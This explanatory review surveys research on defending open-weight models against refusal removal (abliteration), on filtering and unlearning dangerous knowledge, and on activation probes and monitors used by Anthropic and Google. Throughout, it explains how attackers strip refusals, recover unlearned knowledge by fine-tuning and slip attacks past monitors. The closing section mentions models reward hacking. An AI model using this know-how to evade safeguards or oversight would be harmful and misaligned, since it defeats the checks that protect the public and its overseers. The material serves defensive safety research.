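Most chat models refuse in a few stock phrases. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. They fine-tuned three models on longer refusals to spread the signal over many tokens and several directions. Each refusal described the topic neutrally, clearly declined the request and explained why the request was wrong.

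After ablation, the version of Llama 2 7B trained to give longer refusals refused 92.7% of 550 harmful questions, compared with 20.7% for the ordinary version. The longer-refusal versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 90.9% and 96.7%, compared with 15.1% and 13.6% for the ordinary versions. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 9 percentage points in the longer-refusal models and by 78 to 80 points in the ordinary ones.

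The researchers let the attacker adapt somewhat by estimating new directions from each defended model and choosing the one that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. Ablation also did more damage to the defended models. The defended Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, while the ordinary version lost less than a point. This fits the idea that longer refusals tie refusal more closely to other abilities.

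The scoring may exaggerate the benefit, however. An automatic judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, so a reply that gave the neutral description without refusing could still count as a refusal. The researchers also removed only one direction at a time and did not measure whether the models had begun refusing more harmless requests.

### Spoiling the attacker's estimate

Direction-based tools depend on the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add a large false signal to that difference. Their method, DDO, takes over a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each one measures a, the activation's component along the refusal direction, and adds this vector to the residual stream:

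s · g(a) · u

The vector u is at right angles to the refusal direction, and s sets the strength of the decoy. The function g is close to zero when a is well below zero and grows roughly as a² when a is large and positive, as it tends to be for harmful requests.

Suppose the real refusal signal contributes 1 unit to the difference between the averages and the decoy contributes 10 units at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the attacker's estimate and the refusal direction is then 1/√(1² + 10²), or about 0.1. Removing the estimated direction mostly removes the decoy, and a vector that points purely along the refusal direction loses only about 1% of its refusal component.

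On Llama 3 8B, DDO lowered the success rate of standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. Against an automated tool that searches for the most effective edit to the weights, it lowered the rate from 88.7% to 18%. Each optimisation run takes about two minutes on one data-centre GPU and leaves the rest of the model's weights unchanged. The optimisation matters, because random decoys at right angles to the refusal direction lowered standard ablation's success rate only to 72.3%.

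*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a defence that corrupts the activations at one layer, where the attacker reads them, and repairs them at the next. The paper tested it on four models of 1 to 12 billion parameters against an automated search for edits that barely changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. The most effective edit left an average refusal rate of 71.75%, compared with 16.25% without the defence. When the search allowed larger changes to behaviour on harmless prompts, the refusal rate with the defence fell to 54%. The tests covered only the search tool's default method for estimating the refusal direction.

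A simpler way of disguising refusal was less effective. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaced the activations that cause refusal with random substitutes and adjusted later layers to read them. This raised refusal after abliteration by 2.16 points on Llama 3 8B and by 14.70 points on Gemma 2 9B, which also lost more general ability.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to shrink the real signal instead of hiding it. They measure how well a layer separates harmful from harmless requests along the estimated refusal direction:

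d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average components for harmful and harmless requests, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. If the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, d is 8. If training moves the averages to 3.2 and 2.8, d falls to 0.08, and the difference between the averages is small compared with the variation among requests of the same kind. INSEP repeatedly selects the requests that are still easiest to separate and trains on those. Other terms in the loss preserve the model's refusals and its normal answers. The model must still distinguish harmful requests somehow to refuse them, so the method hides this information from the attacker's usual analysis without deleting it.

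### False answers after refusal removal

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that the attacker will remove the model's refusals. He trains the model under simulated abliteration to answer hazardous requests fluently but with a critical error. Separate training preserves the unedited model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests.

He used a harmless marker phrase to check that training could make a behaviour depend on ablation. When Qwen3-14B was trained on the phrase only under simulated ablation, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of replies before a real ablation and 99.98% after. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% of replies before ablation and 0.14% after.

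Russinovich then applied the full method to eight models of 9 to 122 billion parameters, and seven met the targets he had set in advance. After he ablated those seven, 51% to 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained an error that would make the procedure fail. This was 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for undefended models after the same kind of attack. An AI judge made most of these assessments.

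An attacker can ask the same question many times and combine the answers. A majority vote over 64 answers produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test prompts on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. An attacker can also add outside information. Fine-tuning the ablated Qwen3-14B on another model's unchecked answers reduced the share of answers with a fatal error from 83% to 30%.

The method also creates risks. A procedure that fails can still be dangerous, and an audit found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9% of the defended models' outputs, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. People who download stripped models for harmless reasons could receive confident falsehoods without knowing that the model had this training. Even before any attack, the defence made wrong values about five percentage points more common in gpt-oss-20b's answers about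 harmless laboratory protocols. Russinovich considers disclosure to users a condition of deployment.

### Safety in pretraining

Developers can also build safety into the pretraining data, for example by including refusals or labelling unsafe passages. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* tested whether these measures survive abliteration, the removal of refusal directions. The study compared SmolLM2-1.7B checkpoints, trained with different combinations of safety measures, with several widely used open models. It sent 100 prompts, split between harmful and harmless, to each of 20 systems in original and abliterated form.

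According to Young, the checkpoint with the full set of pretraining measures was the most robust of the SmolLM2 versions, and Qwen3 resisted abliteration in one set-up. Each system was tested on only about 50 harmful prompts, so a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points, and small differences between recipes mean little. The result is promising because these measures don't require developers to guess how an attacker will estimate a direction. But results from a model with 1.7 billion parameters are weak evidence about the far larger models that matter most for misuse.

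### Attackers who adapt

Muhamed and colleagues compared DDO with several trained defences on Llama 3 8B. They tested standard ablation, the automated tool and an iterative attack that removes a direction, estimates a new one from the edited model and repeats this up to eight times. RepBend, one of the trained defences, reshapes the model's internal representations during training, as circuit breakers do.

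| Defence | Standard ablation | Automated tool | Repeated estimation (worst result) | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | not given | 94.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |
| Latent adversarial training | 6.8 | 82.3 | not given | 20.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| DDO | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 | 91.6 |

*The first three columns of figures give attack success rates and the last gives the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that the model answered, all in per cent. The DDO figure for repeated estimation is for a version with more varied decoys.*

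ReFAT protects well against standard ablation but barely against the automated tool. The ReFAT-trained model also answered far fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones than Yu and colleagues had reported, though the two studies used different prompts and judges. With repeated estimation, the attacker eventually got every defended model listed to give harmful answers to more than half of the requests.

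Results on one model don't carry over reliably to another. RepBend was the best defence against the automated tool on Llama 3, but standard ablation succeeded against it 81% of the time on Mistral 7B. With circuit breakers, standard ablation succeeded 1.1% of the time on Llama 3 but 77.6% of the time on Qwen3-8B. Muhamed and colleagues tried only a few settings for each rival defence on the models other than Llama, so better tuning might have helped.

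Brugere and colleagues ran a broader comparison of seven defences and five attacks on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their score multiplies safety under attack by the quality of the replies and by the share of general knowledge the model retains, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything or writing nonsense. The average score was 0.47 for undefended models, 0.80 for INSEP, 0.56 for ART, 0.39 for ReFAT and 0.38 for refusal aliases. On Gemma 2 2B, refusal aliases reduced harmful answers almost to zero, but only 17% of the replies addressed the question. The six defences other than INSEP each scored worse than no defence on at least one model.

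INSEP's lead is probably smaller than it looks. Its developers ran the comparison and used the rival methods' published settings. When they tuned circuit breakers on Qwen2.5-7B, their score rose from 0.46 to 0.76, still below INSEP's 0.86. INSEP was also the only method trained explicitly against prefilling, one of the five attacks, and the attacker's prompts largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses optimisation to find a new direction in the defended model.

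DDO and *Fool's Gold* also rely on the attacker not having an undefended copy of the model. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that platforms could apply DDO before redistributing a model, but if the original weights are already public, an attacker can download those instead. The same applies to any defence added after release. To deter attackers, developers therefore have to use these methods before they first publish the weights.

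### Removal that needs no direction

Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these defences against Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), which makes a model's outputs on harmful requests resemble its outputs on harmless ones. Young warns that defences built around direction estimation may become less useful if tools for removing refusals stop relying on it.

Decoys seem especially vulnerable to an optimiser like ARA, which might remove them along with the real refusal signal because both are differences between harmful and harmless outputs. INSEP reduces the difference along one direction, but the model must keep some other difference in order to refuse, and ARA might find it. Training under ablation could hold up better if it gives the model several independent ways to refuse, but it may not do so. Young cites a study of a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training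 moved refusal to an earlier layer without spreading it over more dimensions.

Prefilling also doesn't estimate a direction, so it gives some indirect evidence. In Brugere and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, where harm was scored from 0 to 1, prefilling produced an average score of 0.10 on the undefended model, 0.30 with ART and 0.53 with ReFAT. Training against ablation apparently made prefilling more effective on that model. With INSEP, which includes training against prefilling, the score was 0.02.

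*Fool's Gold* has come closest to a relevant test. Russinovich used reinforcement learning to reward the defended Qwen3-14B for complying, without estimating a direction or checking whether the answers were correct. In two versions of this attack, 53% and 62.5% of the answers to new hazardous requests still contained a fatal error, compared with 7% to 8% for undefended models after the same training. The false answers survived because they satisfied the reward for compliance. They might survive ARA for a similar reason, since ARA also targets compliance without checking facts. However, Russinovich trained the behaviour to appear after a directional edit, and ARA changes the weights differently.

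## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

All the defences against ablation described so far leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. If a developer keeps that knowledge out, an attacker who removes the refusals gets a model that complies with dangerous requests but answers them badly. Neither directional ablation nor ARA can add a fact the model never learned, so the attacker has to find texts that contain it.

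### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. They wanted a model that knew little about biological threats but was otherwise normal.

Their filter works in two stages. First, a simple text search looks for technical terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, which classifies each one as concerning either the hazardous subjects or just ordinary biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass the text search, so the classifier processes only the remaining 8% or so. It used an estimated 0.83%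 of the computation needed to train the model.

The researchers filtered most of the training data more crudely, using the text search without the classifier. The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. For the web text, the researchers discarded every document the text search flagged, which was 8.42% of the total. In the final phase, they did the same for one filtered model, but for another they had the classifier review the flagged documents, which roughly halved the number discarded.

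O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model doesn't see the options together, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers observed no loss on tests of non-biological knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

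They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the hazardous subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text also had no effect on the filtered models, though it quickly undid circuit breakers.

Attacks on the activations were surprisingly good at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, which seems to contradict the idea that editing cannot release missing knowledge. But the attacks did not work on the harder version of the test, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that they made the models better at guessing from the options.

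The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the model false biology. They had another model rewrite the hazardous documents to include errors, then added the rewritten documents to the final phase of training. This brought no convincing benefit, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores.

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard an article that contains one dangerous paragraph or keep the paragraph too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving the neighbouring subject of biology. To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that separates a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which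 people can describe in words. They chose 600 features connected with medicine, marked the tokens that strongly activated them, and used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute.

With token filtering, a model of 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. After refusal training on medical questions, the token-filtered model also refused new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other requests. Interpretability helped the defender here, and an attacker cannot reverse the labelling by editing the finished model.

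### Why unlearning usually hides knowledge

Filtering can't help a model that has already been trained, and repeating the pretraining costs as much as the first run. Unlearning is much cheaper. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on dangerous text. The effect is hard to confine to one subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used gradient ascent to remove biosecurity knowledge from three recent open-weight models, and all three fell to chance on the biosecurity test and to zero on school mathematics.

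RMU, the method that researchers most often use for comparison, is gentler. It trains the model to minimise

E_d ‖a(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_g ‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖²

a(x) is the activation at one chosen layer, and a₀(x) is its value before unlearning. E_d is an average over dangerous text, and E_g is an average over general text. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets its size, and α sets how strongly the training protects general ability. RMU pushes the activation on dangerous text towards the same meaningless vector, so later layers get no useful information from it. On general text, it keeps the activation close to a₀(x).

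This objective doesn't require the model to erase the knowledge. The loss is low as long as the model scrambles the signal at one layer, even if the facts are still in the weights. Fine-tuning then only has to undo the scrambling, which takes far less training than teaching the model the subject.

Jin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each unlearned model on 250 million tokens of general instructions and answers, with the life-science material removed. RMU had lowered Qwen3.5-35B's score on the biosecurity test from 83.2% to 44.1%, and the fine-tuning brought it back to 78.3%. The score of Intern-S2, a scientific model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, rose from 37.4% to 82.0%, close to the original 83.4%. Gemma 4 26B recovered less, from 29.2% to 60.8%, against an original 78.9%. Training on 250 million tokens is a lot by an attacker's standards, but a business adapting the model for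 customer service might do as much, and it would restore the knowledge without intending to or having any dangerous data.

An attacker needs much less training with relevant text. In Che and colleagues' tampering study, 16 or fewer training steps recovered most of what unlearning had suppressed. Editing the activations might also work against RMU, because RMU moves the activations for every dangerous input towards one vector, which leaves a consistent signal, much as refusal training does.

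### Training knowledge into parts that can be deleted

Unlearning is hard partly because a model stores dangerous and harmless knowledge in the same weights. A developer can prevent some of this mixing during pretraining by reserving a small part of the network for the dangerous subject and letting texts on that subject update only that part. The developer then deletes that part before release. Like abliteration, this is an internal edit, but the defender makes it before attackers have the weights.

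*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the technique. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, it directed updates from 20 virology-related tokens into 80 units in each of eight layers, then removed those units. After retraining on virology data, the model's loss was still up by 0.182 on hazardous biology text, compared with 0.032 on general web text. The damage extended beyond the 20 tokens, so the removed units had absorbed more of the subject than those tokens covered.

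Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The method applies a different rule to each kind of training text.

| Training text | Weights the model uses | Weights the training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
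| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rule for harmless text trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so little damage is done when the developer deletes them after training by setting them to zero.

The main attraction of gradient masking is that it tolerates labelling mistakes, which are common. Shilov and colleagues point out that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If a developer relaxes the filter to keep more harmless text, some dangerous text will get through, and an ordinary model will learn from it. With gradient masking, much of that learning still ends up in the reserved weights. Once those weights begin to specialise in a subject, they respond to it more strongly than the other weights do, so unlabelled text about it changes them the most.

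The researchers measured this by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. With a filter, leakage would have been 100%, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest in this experiment had only 64 million parameters.

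In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forbidden subject. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. They compared this model with two trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general ability, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Masking took about 5 to 6% more computation.

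They then fine-tuned each model on biology until it matched a model with its biology knowledge intact. A model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps, the weakly filtered model 325, and the strictly filtered and masked models 350 each. Masking took seven times as many steps to undo as unlearning, but no more than strict filtering, which requires no interpretability. Masking helps when labels are poor or when a filter would discard too much useful text.

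Masking may also save money for a developer that wants several versions of a model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a removable module for each of four subjects, which were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. After one training run, they could delete any combination of modules, whereas filtering would have required a training run for each version. A company could serve the full model to vetted researchers and publish the weights of a version with modules removed.

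Across models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results were close to those of filtering. When half the labels were missing, the modular model retained much less knowledge of the removed subjects than the filtered model did. It performed on those subjects like an ordinary model given 60% of the training, while the filtered model performed like one given 85%. The relearning tests used only about half a million tokens per subject, so they show little about a determined attacker. The researchers also didn't check whether the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

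Both methods have to be in place when pretraining starts. Jin and colleagues tried something similar on finished models. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. They added eight new experts to every layer, copied from the ones most used for dangerous text. In further training, dangerous text could change only the new experts, and general text could change only the old ones. They then deleted the new experts and used RMU to clean up what remained.

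| Model | Original | Experts deleted | Experts deleted, then RMU | The same model after fine-tuning | Fine-tuned before the final deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 55.7 | 41.3 |

*Percentage of biosecurity questions answered correctly. The fine-tuning is the unrelated 250 million tokens described above.*

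Jin and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the developer puts the experts back for fine-tuning and deletes them afterwards. But someone who downloads the model has only the stripped version, so the second-to-last column is the relevant one for open weights. On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to its level before the RMU step. It seems to have undone the unlearning but not the deletion, which had removed only about 20 points. The result is still better than with RMU alone. The paper reports no fine-tuning on biology texts after release, which is what an attacker would try.

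### The price of putting knowledge back

Studies disagree about how much longer filtering lasts than unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found that it lasted more than ten times as long, and Shilov and colleagues found about seven times. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. The studies differ in subject, model size and definition of recovery, and a stricter filter leaves the attacker more to teach.

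Developers can make relearning slower still by using the documents they filtered out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on filtered text and took one gradient ascent step on the removed medical documents after every 50 ordinary steps. Gradient ascent did much less harm than it does to a finished model, perhaps because the ordinary steps in between repaired the damage. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.23 million after token filtering. The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest.

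In absolute terms, 2.09 million tokens is very little. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained this model on roughly 20 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter, so the attacker needed about 0.01% as much text as the developer. On medical exam questions, the model's advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

Developers of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text often leave viral proteins out of the training data as a safeguard. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Filtering made the models worse at predicting properties of viral proteins and left their other abilities mostly intact, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance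 for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

They also estimated the cost of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. One fine-tuning run would take about ten hours on a single data-centre processor and cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues present 10,000 steps as the amount of fine-tuning their models resisted, but Maiwald and colleagues treat it as roughly the amount needed to reverse the safeguard. They conclude that an attacker with the right data could reverse it for less than $100. That is about a hundred times the *Badllama 3* estimate for removing the refusals of a model of similar size, but almost anyone could still afford it.

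O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the real obstacle, though nobody has measured how good it has to be. They note that the hazardous-biology documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. That sum includes the test questions, so it overstates the cost of the training texts. But those texts are a fairly harmless substitute for really dangerous material, which would be harder to collect and check.

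How well filtering works depends on the subject. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so filtering it out of a model's training data does little unless someone also restricts access to it. Maiwald and colleagues think such restrictions could work, because models trained without data on one family of viruses learned little about it from the others. For the developer, filtering is still a better trade-off than most tamper-resistant training. It adds about 1% to the cost of training and does little harm to the finished model, while TAR removes a good deal of the model's general knowledge.

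### Documents, habits and hacking

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers mostly prevented this, because they disrupt the processing of dangerous text wherever it comes from. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the documents.

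The researchers reply that someone who can find the right document can read it without a model's help. That is true of a single fact in an abstract, but the argument is weaker when a novice needs several specialist papers explained and combined, because a capable model with a search tool can attempt that.

OpenAI removed hazardous texts from the pretraining data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues list the company's own worst-case study as evidence that the filter was ineffective. They suspect that results depend heavily on how a developer does the filtering. Outsiders can't easily check this because model documentation often omits how much data the developer removed and how much computation it used for filtering.

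Casper and colleagues also find that filtering narrow scientific topics out of training data has not produced lasting safeguards. The model can still learn most of the background to a narrow topic from the remaining data, so an attacker may have little left to teach it.

Filtering training data seems less effective against harmful behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that technical knowledge consists of precise facts from a small number of documents, so removing the documents removes the facts. But a model needs no precise facts to become rude or willing to attempt harmful requests, and can learn this from almost anything. If so, filtering cannot replace refusal training.

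Offensive hacking may be the hardest case because it uses the same skills as writing and repairing software. Roland and colleagues warn that heavily overlapping capabilities may be impossible to separate by any method. Existing experiments don't show whether this is true of hacking. Roland and colleagues removed what a model had learned from academic papers on cybersecurity but left ordinary programming code in the main training data. Jin and colleagues lowered Qwen3.5's score on a multiple-choice cybersecurity test from 57.6% to 28.2%, with little effect on most general tests. On Gemma 4, the same treatment cut the school mathematics score from 71.4% to 53.6%, though later fine-tuning reversed most of the drop.

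Neither study tested whether the stripped models could write a program or find a flaw in one. A model that fails a quiz on attack techniques might still find a vulnerability by reading the code carefully. If a developer removed enough programming data to prevent that, few programmers would want the model.

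## Monitoring a model's internal activity, and who can do it

If a developer can't remove hacking skills from a model without ruining it as a programming tool, whoever runs the model can still watch for people who misuse those skills. They can have a second language model read every conversation, but this is expensive. If they have white-box access, they can instead read the activations that the model already computes.

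### How a probe works

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in an activation x by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and passes the total z through the logistic function σ:

z = w · x + b

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The result p lies between 0 and 1, so the operator can read it as an estimate of how likely the text is to be harmful. Suppose each activation has two entries, w is (1.5, −0.5) and b is −2. An activation of (4, 2) gives z = 3 and p = 0.95, while (1, 1) gives z = −1 and p = 0.27.

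*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline method, which starts with a set of labelled texts. The developer runs the model on them, records the activations at one layer, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the harmful texts and low for the rest, without changing the model's own weights. A linear probe and directional ablation both begin with a dot product between the activation and a chosen direction, but only ablation then subtracts the activation's component along that direction.

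A probe needs little extra computation because it reads activations the model has already computed. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the computation needed to monitor Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

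Labels are harder to get right if the probe has to stop a reply while the model is still writing it. A label usually applies to a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may open in exactly the same way as a harmless one. Training on every token equally would teach the probe to be suspicious of the opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged z over 16 tokens at a time, which smooths out isolated spikes, and gave the average at each position t this weight in the loss:

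exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

The sum runs over all positions s in the conversation. If the harmless opening scores −3 and a later passage scores 2, the opening gets 0.7% of the weight and the later passage 99.3%. In a harmless conversation, the same formula puts most of the weight on any passage that scores high by mistake, so training penalises false alarms heavily. In the researchers' tests, the two changes together worked better than either alone.

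### Rare misuse and false alarms

The operator must also choose how high p has to be before the system reacts. A lower threshold catches more misuse but causes more false alarms, and when misuse is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases.

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and 100 of them are attempts at misuse. A probe that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations will flag 90 real cases and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged conversations is misuse, so blocking all of them would be a poor policy.

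The operator can instead send the flagged conversations, which make up 1% of the traffic, to a slower classifier. If that classifier has the same error rates as the probe and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, 81 real cases and about 100 harmless conversations remain flagged. If both monitors tend to make the same mistakes, the second check removes far fewer false alarms.

### Anthropic's two-stage monitor

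Anthropic built its system this way to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model replies. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system marked 0.05% of all queries for refusal. It used about one fortieth as much computation as running a single classifier on all traffic, and one eighth as much as a two-stage system without a probe.

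This saving is the probe's clearest benefit. The earlier two-stage system refused slightly fewer queries (0.036%), and the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. But the probe seems to detect different things from the classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards, its scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone.

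Anthropic also paid people to attack the full system. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, defined as a method that got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight. Attackers had found five serious weaknesses in the two-stage system without a probe, in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two, so finding one doesn't show that the probe made the system harder to beat. Experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, had also found methods that worked on every question against the earlier system.

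### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Hacking is harder to monitor because malicious requests closely resemble the questions that programmers and security staff ask every day. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on users' prompts, and compared them with ordinary language models instructed to classify the same prompts. When choosing thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

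| Test prompts | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
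| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks that a model disguised as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

*Error rates in per cent.*

The simple probe missed almost all attacks in very long prompts because it averages its score over all the tokens. If a 100-token request scores 10 per token and the other 899,900 tokens score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a short request still produces a high score.

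Taking a maximum can cause false alarms on long prompts, because a longer prompt has more chances to score high by accident. One design that used the highest single-token scores flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts directly was possible but 22 times as expensive.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than the selected probe on the researchers' overall measure, with a weighted error of 2.04% against 2.64%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Combining a probe with a language model worked well here, as it had at Anthropic. When the probe classified the clear cases and Flash handled only the uncertain ones, the pair made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the margins of error were wide.

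Google has since put probes into its public Gemini services. But the error rates above come from test sets, and Kramár and colleagues do not report how the deployed probes perform. They also say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

Low-overhead monitoring is also possible without interpretability. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude to assess each conversation after it has replied. This adds little computation because the system has already stored its calculations for the conversation and Claude's assessment is short. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier rated high priority. These figures measure agreement with another AI system,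 so they don't show how much misuse both missed. But the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, and it is likely to improve as the model does. Unlike self-assessment, probes can work before the reply is finished.

### Monitoring what the model does

Companies are also using white-box access to look for misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for the company's internal traffic, with activation probes as the lowest layer, below a reviewing model, an investigative agent and human staff. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat on a task to score well, and that probes detect it in real time.

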